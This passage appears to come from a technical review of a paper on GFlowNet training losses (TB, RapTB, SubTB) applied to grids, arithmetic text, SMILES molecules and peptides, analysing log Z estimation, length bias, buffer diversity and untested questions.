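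An inaccurate estimate of log Z may be another cause, though this is an inference from the published settings that no run has tested. In the first row, log Z ended at 0.06. If λ was 50, the true value is roughly 50 plus the logarithm of the frozen model's total probability of a correct answer, so 0.06 would be right only if that probability were about 2 in 10^22. Wang and colleagues list one learning rate, 0.0001, and 5,000 training steps. If log Z used the same rate, it could have moved by only about 0.5.

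When log Z is far too low, TB raises the probability of whatever it trains on, as it did on the 2-by-2 grid, and with replayed texts these increases do not average out. The replay ratio was 0.7, so TB would mostly imitate the texts in its buffer, which fits all four TB results in the table. Raising the learning rate for log Z, as in the grid experiments, or estimating log Z from the batch would test this explanation.

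### A denser loss and a more varied buffer

RapTB keeps the TB loss and adds a term for each partial text. Let δ_k be the TB log-ratio if the text had stopped after k tokens. The added term uses δ_k − δ₀, so log Z cancels. It also replaces the partial text's score with a blend based on the best scores that appear later in the same text, so the opening immediately gets credit for a good ending.

A partial expression such as "4×" is worth nothing by itself but receives this credit if the model continues it to "4×6". The extra term is therefore generally above zero even for a perfect sampler, so minimising the combined loss can move the model away from the correct distribution. The shift is small when the extra term has a small weight, and Wang and colleagues use a weight of 0.25.

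The varied buffer keeps a set of texts chosen jointly for high reward, a spread of lengths and similarity to the texts left out, so that each omitted text has a close match in the buffer. Updating the buffer adds about 10 milliseconds per training step.

In a molecule task used to test both changes, the model completed a scaffold with up to 10 tokens of SMILES, a text notation for molecules, and the score measured how drug-like the result was. With a buffer of high-reward molecules, 60% of TB's completions had only one or two tokens. Of its completions with at least seven tokens, 41% began with the same seven. RapTB reduced that share to 13%. The varied buffer reduced it to about 2% with either loss, and the average scores were then nearly equal, at 0.842 for TB and 0.844 for RapTB.

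TB's preference for short completions, which Wang and colleagues call a length bias, persisted in models with 3, 8 and 32 billion parameters. But a proportional sampler may also prefer short completions, because every extra token lowers P_ref. When the researchers removed P_ref from the reward, all of TB's valid completions were 10 tokens long, the maximum, so length depends heavily on the target. Without the correct length distribution, we can't tell how much of the preference is an error. The repeated openings are better evidence of collapse, although they too have no exact target for comparison.

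### Why subtrajectory balance failed on text

SubTB did well on the large grids and on RNA but badly on text. Only a third of its SMILES completions were valid, and the figure was still just 80% in the 32-billion-parameter model. However, this was a different version of the loss. On the grids, the network learned a separate flow F(s) for each state. The version for text saves that output by using an equation that holds for a correct sampler:

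$$F(s) = \frac{R(s)}{P_F(\text{stop} \mid s)}.$$

The stopping probability now appears in the loss for every piece of text that begins or ends at s. The model can reduce many of these losses at once by changing when it stops, without learning which tokens to write. In the arithmetic task, the average log-probability of stopping where the text ended was about −80, so the model almost never stopped before reaching the length limit.

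When Wang and colleagues kept only the pieces that begin at the start of the text and restored a learned log Z, accuracy returned to nearly 100%. This supports their diagnosis but leaves open whether SubTB with a separate flow for each partial text would work as well for language models as it does on grids.

The same problem distorted a new peptide test. SubTB's peptides scored 21.4 for diversity on an edit-distance measure, compared with 7.4 for TB, but much of that lead comes from length, since SubTB's peptides averaged 49 amino acids and TB's averaged 17. RapTB with the varied buffer scored 16.9 with an average length of 26.

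### What remains untested

Outside the grids, there is no good test of whether TB gives several known modes their correct relative weights. The arithmetic task comes closest, but Wang and colleagues compare the frequency of each token at each position with its frequency in the full list of correct answers. A model can match those frequencies while missing many combinations of tokens. The list also weights every answer equally, whereas a reward that includes P_ref gives more weight to answers that are more probable under the frozen model, so a perfect sampler for that reward would not match the list.

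A direct test would take little computation, because one pass through the model gives the exact probability of an answer as the product of its token probabilities. Dividing the probability of every correct answer by its reward would show which answers the model misses and which it over-samples. The same test could compare TB with and without an auxiliary sampler such as a Teacher, the remedy that worked best on large grids. The arithmetic experiments did not include this remedy.
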